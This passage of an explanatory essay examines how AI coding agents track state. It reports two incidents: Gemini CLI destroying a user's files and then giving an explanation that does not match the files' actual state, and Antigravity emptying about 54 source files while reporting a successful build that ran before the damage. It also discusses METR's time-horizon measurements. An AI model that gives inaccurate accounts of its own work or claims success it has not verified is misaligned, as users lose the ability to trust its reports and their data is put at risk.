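The agent's own explanation is much weaker evidence. *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, Gupta's account of the incident, quotes it at length. The agent wrote that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently" and that it had misinterpreted the moves as successful. It also wrote that the moves had sent the files to an unknown location, which doesn't fit the account in which the files overwrote one another. So the agent may still have been wrong about the state of the files when it wrote the explanation. The explanation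 also came after the damage, so unlike a thought that comes before an action, it can't have influenced what the agent did.

### A command that emptied its own input

A user's report on Google's developer forum, *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, describes a mistake inside a single command. Antigravity, another Google coding tool, had to edit many files at once and ran a line of Python equivalent to this:

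`open(path, "w").write(transform(open(path, "r").read()))`

Python first opens the file for writing, which empties it, and then reads it. There is no text left to change, even though the line looks as if it reads the file, changes the text and writes it back. In planning terms, the first operation deletes a fact that the second one needs, just as unstacking block A deletes "hand empty" before the agent tries to pick up B.

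The command damaged about 54 files, and a comparison with the saved version showed roughly 6,000 deleted lines. Antigravity had reported a successful build, but the build ran before the command, so it didn't test the damaged files. The tool's undo function didn't restore the files.

This mechanism is more certain than the one in the Gemini case, because anyone can run the line and see that it empties a file. It is less clear that poor state tracking caused the error. Human programmers make the same mistake, and the model may have copied a bad pattern without considering the order of operations.

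Neither incident shows how often such failures happen. People report cases where an agent destroys something, but rarely those where it creates a folder and moves the files correctly. Mistakes that nobody notices also go unreported. Estimating a rate requires a count of all attempts, as in the simulator experiments on precondition violations. Finding the cause of a failure would require the true state and the agent's estimate of it at every step. Song and Cai had both in their puzzles, but ordinary tools rarely log either.

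### What long successful jobs imply

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has collected evidence of long successful work. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this length as the time a skilled person would need, not how long the model runs. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time for each task. For GPT-5, a model from 2025, the horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the trend continued in November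 and that measuring it is getting harder.

These tasks would be very hard for an agent that couldn't track a lot of state. METR excludes jobs that split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. An agent that forgot which files it had changed or which fixes had failed would keep repeating the same work. Success on these tasks is therefore evidence that the agent and its tools together track state in the behavioural sense. It doesn't show whether that state is in the model's activations, its written reasoning or the files it can reread.

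Agents probably rely on frequent feedback for part of their tracking. A coding agent can list a folder, run a test or read an error message within seconds, and its earlier work stays on the disk. Suppose a job takes 1,000 actions and the agent makes a mistake in 1% of them. If any mistake ruined the job, the chance of success would be $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. If feedback led the agent to repair 95% of its mistakes, only 0.05% of actions would leave an unrepaired mistake, and the chance of success would rise to $0.9995^{1000} \approx 0.61$. A 50% success rate on long jobs could therefore come from nearly perfect tracking, or from mediocre tracking and good repairs.

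Random slips are also not the main reason agents fail METR's tasks, judging by the older results for GPT-5. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If slips were equally likely at every step, tasks of similar length should have similar success rates. Something about particular tasks must therefore make the model fail repeatedly. The cause could be a hidden dependency, but it could equally be missing knowledge or a difficult algorithm.

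The horizon lengths are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 16 hours, the longest that could reliably be measured with METR's earlier tasks, could therefore be anywhere from about 7 to 37 hours. Even 7 hours is most of a working day, so this uncertainty hardly affects the argument about state tracking.

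A bigger limitation is the kind of work METR tests. Computers can score its standard tasks automatically, and the task descriptions contain what the agent needs. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

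Poor state tracking might explain some of that gap, since part of a real project's state is in conversations and colleagues' memories, where an agent can't look it up. But real projects also have vaguer goals and stricter judges, which might explain some of it too. In METR's November tests, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model can fail at that task through poor judgment even if it keeps accurate track of the files it has written.
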